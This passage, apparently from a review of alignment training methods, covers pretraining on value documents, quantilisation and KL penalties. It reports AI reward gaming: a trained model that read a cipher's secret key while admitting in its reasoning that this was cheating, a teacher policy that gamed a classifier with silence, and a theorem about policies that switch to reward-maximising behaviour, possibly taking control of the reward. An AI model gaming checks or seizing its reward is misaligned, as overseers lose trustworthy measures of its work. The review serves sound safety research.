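| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | Up to 600 billion tokens, partly rewritten | One pass through mathematics problems | Kept, especially with early starts |
| Li and colleagues (safety judgements) | 1.7 billion | 100 billion tokens with judgements | Harmful answers | Kept only with the provider's safeguards |
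| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens of documents | About 4 billion tokens of conversations, then DPO | Kept |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | About 5 million tokens | 5,000 ordinary instructions | Gone |
| Li and colleagues (explained values) | 32 billion | 41 million tokens | Up to 80,000 examples of good behaviour | Kept, except in Qwen3 with many reasoning examples |
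| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Haiku class | Constitution documents | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Kept |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens | Reasoning training without safety data | Mostly gone outside the original questions |

The early datasets differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000, so we can't tell from these studies how much early training is enough. The elasticity theory implies that the effects of a few million tokens added after pretraining should be no harder to undo than those of any other small dataset, which fits the result on animal compassion.

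What later training teaches may matter as much as how much of it there is. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, and Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning included 150,000 safety examples, so in both cases later training may have reinforced what the models had learned from the documents. The advantage mostly vanished in the two studies whose later training was unrelated to the values in question. Sam and colleagues' models did stay safer after unrelated training, but that training was short and the models had seen far more early data.

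Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, because there were successes and failures among both small and large models. The longest pretraining experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. OpenAI did, and its result is the main reason to doubt that the gains from documents would carry over to current reasoning models.

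### Expense, mistakes and missing knowledge

Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised Nvidia chip. They did not have enough computing time to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they don't know how much of the small loss in ability was due to chance. Adding documents near the end of base training takes much less computing and lets a developer try several versions from the same starting point.

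Mistakes are also slower to correct when feedback starts during pretraining. If a scorer rates post-training data wrongly, the developer can return to the base model and repeat post-training. If it rates the pretraining text wrongly, the error is in the base model itself, and a method that makes good habits hard to remove would also make the resulting bad habits hard to remove.

Even the cheaper version is difficult to get right. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes weeks of failed attempts with Gemini 3 Flash, which often severely reduced the model's abilities. The models could list the intended values before they reliably acted on them. Many of the early documents shared a plot in which someone criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right, which the team thinks taught the wrong lesson. The final version improved behaviour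 on most tests without a significant loss of ability, while fine-tuning on example conversations improved it on every test.

Removing harmful text creates a different problem, because a model may need examples of harm to learn to avoid it. Among Sam and colleagues' base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Filtering can also fail because a model can infer the removed information from the remaining text. In their project on safety judgements, Li and colleagues showed this with a 135-million-parameter model and invented facts about drugs. They allowed the training text to say that a drug causes heart failure, which a patient might need to know, but removed every passage that started from heart failure and named a drug to cause it. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43% of requests for a drug that would cause a harmful outcome. Removing all mention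 of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated such answers but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

Tice and colleagues' filtered model behaved better than the ordinary one, so removing text can help when the text mainly gives the model a bad example to imitate. Adding documents about well-behaved AI helped much more. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it chose otherwise, so the model learns about the danger and the preferred response together.

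## Should training keep a model close to its base?

Later training moves a model away from its base, and the developer has to decide how far it may go. The case for staying close is that people have long lived with advice, code and arguments written by other people, most of which do no great harm, but have no comparable experience with the answers that score highest under a particular reward model. Keeping the model close to human text limits how far training can exploit errors in the labels, even if the developer doesn't know in advance what those errors are.

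### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this idea as quantilisation in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A program that always picks the most profitable strategy will crash the market if that makes the most money. A quantiliser instead ranks the strategies in a trusted distribution, such as those human traders use, and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

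This makes no strategy more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Provided that harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the traders' strategies would cause a crash costing $1 billion, so a strategy drawn at random has an expected harm of $100,000. In the worst case, all the strategies that cause crashes rank in the top tenth by profit. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would then cause a crash one time in 1,000, raising the expected harm tenfold to $1 million. Best-of-10 also raises expected harm at most tenfold, because best-of-n returns no answer more than n times as often as the model writes it.

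A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare harms than a quantiliser does. A quantiliser's divergence from the trusted distribution is log(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. The table compares the highest chance of a crash under a quantiliser with the highest chance under any policy with the same divergence.

| Fraction sampled (q) | KL divergence (nats) | Quantiliser | Any policy with the same divergence |
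|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.1% | 32% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use all the divergence it is allowed on one kind of strategy. It would do so only if that strategy scored far higher than anything else, which is what happens when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

### Good and bad departures

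Human text also contains falsehood and malice that people want training to remove, and limiting how far a model can move from its base restricts these corrections as much as it restricts exploits. In the smashed-mirror example, the reference model mentions broken glass 1% of the time and bad luck otherwise. If the ranking puts broken glass first, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives the right answer only 10% of the time. Lowering q to 0.01 makes it always right, but any rare harm that also ranks highly can then become 100 times as likely as in the reference model.

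A better reference model eases this conflict. If fine-tuning on example answers has already raised the probability of the right answer to 20%, q = 0.2 is enough, and no rare harm can become more than five times as likely as it was in the fine-tuned model. But if fine-tuning made a harm more common, the limit is five times that higher rate.

### Sentences and plans

The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to whole plans or to single steps. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and people who reach any given step take it 10% of the time. The whole plan then has a probability of one in 10 billion. Sampling from the best tenth of all plans raises this to at most one in a billion. But a model that samples from the best tenth of actions at every step could carry out the plan every time, if the plan's next step always scored highest.

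Some sceptics suspect that the KL penalty in RLHF similarly keeps sentences natural without restraining plans. The formula partly supports this. If the reference model starts a plan once in 1,000 times, making that plan certain adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, but at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 this lowers the score by only 0.14 points. An equally rare new style of greeting would incur the same penalty, since the penalty depends on how improbable the text is and not on its consequences. Once the model has started the plan, it can continue in fluent, ordinary prose with almost no further penalty.

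### Closeness to an imitator

A developer can use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to a model that imitates trusted people, but can't keep it close to the people directly. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference could defeat the purpose of the penalty. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the standard of pretraining. A policy identical to the imitator incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

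#### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that assigns a prior weight to every computable explanation of its data. The weight is 2^−b, where b is the number of bits needed to write the explanation as a program, and the imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

The proof takes any explanation of how people behave and adds an exception: once some event E has happened, act so as to get a nearly maximal score. If E has never happened before, the explanations with and without the exception have made the same predictions, so the data cannot favour either. The exception makes the program longer by Δ bits, which describe the event, the scoring rule and a search for a high-scoring policy. The imitator must therefore give the high-scoring behaviour at least 2^−Δ of the probability after E. A policy that waits for E and then switches to that behaviour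 has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ × log 2 nats. (Cohen and colleagues print a looser bound, Δ / log 2.)

More data about trusted people barely helps, because something new can always happen. As the data grow, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

The result matters for safety only if nearly maximal scores are dangerous, for example because the surest way to get them is to take control of the reward. The size of Δ also matters. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small, since it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even a 100-character program takes 800 bits at 8 bits per character, which makes the bound 555 nats, far above the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for one continuation of a story. However, the theorem counts divergence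 over the agent's whole lifetime, and an allowance of 10 nats per answer would reach 555 after 56 answers if the agent can save what it doesn't use. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it.

#### A test with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They trained a policy to write the teacher's side of a conversation, while the base version of Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's side. A classifier rewarded the policy for positive replies from the student. The policy could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

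With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral. Because empty turns are short, the teacher could collect many of these middling rewards in one conversation, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its allowance in the first few turns, after which silence was the obvious continuation. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

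Ten nats can make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They therefore conclude that the policy is further from people than from Mixtral. However, Mixtral learned from all kinds of web pages, and blank forms and script templates are common online. It may continue the silence because it predicts internet text accurately, rather than because of the open-mindedness that the theorem describes. Either way, the experiment shows that a policy can exploit a badly designed reward within a fairly tight limit.

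#### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns it. If three explanations put an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities may then add up to less than 100%, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people do, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to those people.

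Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently for language models. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it might hold back a system that could otherwise do much better than people.

### Moving the starting point

A developer can apply a strong penalty and still move far from the base model by training in rounds, using the latest policy as the reference model for each round. If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. After k rounds the factor is exp(k × r/β), the same as after one round with β divided by k. In the mirror example with β = 1, one round raises the right answer from 1% to 2.7%, five rounds raise it to 60%, and ten raise it to 99.6%. Ten rounds therefore magnify errors in the reward as much as one round with β = 0.1.

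*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for resetting the reference model in this way. It constructs a case for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO, in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward throughout, but at first it makes the best answer extremely rare. Because the policy learns little from answers it hardly ever writes, recovery can take exponentially many steps.

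A fixed penalty towards the base model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has almost vanished. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round and the policy can still move as far as it needs to. Huang and colleagues prove that variants of PPO and GRPO with resets avoid the problem in a simplified model that learns on top of fixed pretrained features. They measure success by the reward itself, so if the reward contains errors, a method that maximizes it more reliably will also learn those errors more reliably.

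### Recipes without a penalty

Several developers of open models have dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed the KL term from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that outperformed the other open models in its developers' tests. A developer can therefore train a very capable model without the penalty, though these results don't show whether the penalty would have made the model safer.

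Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained small open models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 21% to 33%, but it was unstable, and the reward often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but gave a lower reward overall than training without one, so they set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. They gave no figures for this comparison and left it out of a later version of the paper, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

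#### Drift from the sampler

These developers worry more about drift between the program that generates answers and the one that calculates updates. In large projects, these are separate programs that can give the same token different probabilities. Long tasks make this worse because the policy may change before an answer is finished. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, instability increased after 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

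The remedy is to leave out tokens for which the two programs' probabilities differ too much. For reasoning tasks, GLM-5's developers ignored a token if one probability was more than twice the other. Ivison and colleagues ignored a token if the probabilities differed by more than 10 percentage points. If one program gives a token 0.1% and the other gives it 0.3%, the first rule drops the token and the second keeps it. If the probabilities are 50% and 65%, the first rule keeps the token and the second drops it.

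Such rules prevent updates based on unreliable samples, but they don't limit the total distance from the base model, which can keep growing as long as each update uses reliable samples. Huang and colleagues add that the algorithms published for earlier Kimi models keep each update close to the most recent policy even without an explicit penalty, so those models had a reference that moved during training.

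#### Closeness by other means

GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty in one stage but pulled the model back towards its earlier versions in another. They found that training for one goal after another can erode abilities from previous stages. In the final stage, the model therefore writes answers, and training rewards each token by

log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

where the teacher is a saved copy from an earlier stage. Averaged over the model's own answers, this is the KL divergence from the teacher with a minus sign, so training reduces the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. The teachers are copies that had already been through post-training, so this protects what the developers had added as well as what came from pretraining.

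For open-ended conversation, they combined fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges, because a policy can exploit reward models more easily than the other two. They also used answers written by human experts, because they had noticed that training on model output alone tends to produce wordy, formulaic text.

### Checkable rewards and human approval

Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. But a program that compares a final number with the known solution is equally accurate however unusual the derivation. Staying close to the reference model therefore gives less protection when the reward is checkable, and it may rule out good solutions that people rarely write. *RL's Razor* also found in experiments that reinforcement learning on such rewards tends to keep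 the model fairly close to the reference even without a penalty for moving away.

That reasoning depends on the check being sound. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review the 14,601 tasks they had generated. The reviewer classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as giving away the answer. They repaired most of the flawed tasks and discarded the rest, but a light check of the trained 9-billion-parameter model still turned up two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's internal data. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, but submitted the solution anyway because the instructions didn't forbid it. Both attempts scored zero, so the cheating did not inflate the test results.

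In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned that models are learning to game their grading. Training rewards them for getting high scores from human raters or automatic checks rather than for helping people.

A KL penalty would discourage ways of gaming the reward that are improbable under the reference model. It would do little about shortcuts that programmers often take and write about, since a model trained on their text already assigns those a fair probability. If a model learns to cheat in one round of training and then serves as the reference for the next, the penalty makes the cheating harder to remove.

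### Which errors favour which policy?

| Error | Example | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The reward overrates answers that the reference model rarely writes | Answers far longer than any in the labelled data | Staying close |
| The reward misses a rare but serious harm | A program with a hidden security hole | Staying close, preferably with a cap on how much more likely any answer can become |
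| The reward overrates answers that are already common | Agreement with the user's opinions | Better labels, since even a small departure makes the habit much more common |
| The text repeats a falsehood that raters recognise | Bad luck from a smashed mirror | Moving away |
| The text and the raters share a misconception | A false belief that most people hold | Neither, since both sources support the wrong answer |
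| The text contains few good solutions, and the check is sound | A difficult mathematics problem | Moving away |
| The check is weak, and the shortcut is a familiar one | Code written only to pass the visible tests | A better check |

Most training runs contain several of these errors, and the same β applies to all of them. A value small enough to remove a common superstition also lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes about unusual answers. Developers can partly avoid this conflict by using little or no penalty on tasks where answers can be reliably checked, and a stronger penalty where the reward comes from a model of human approval. They can also correct known falsehoods in the reference model by supervised fine-tuning, then keep the policy close to the corrected model during reinforcement learning.
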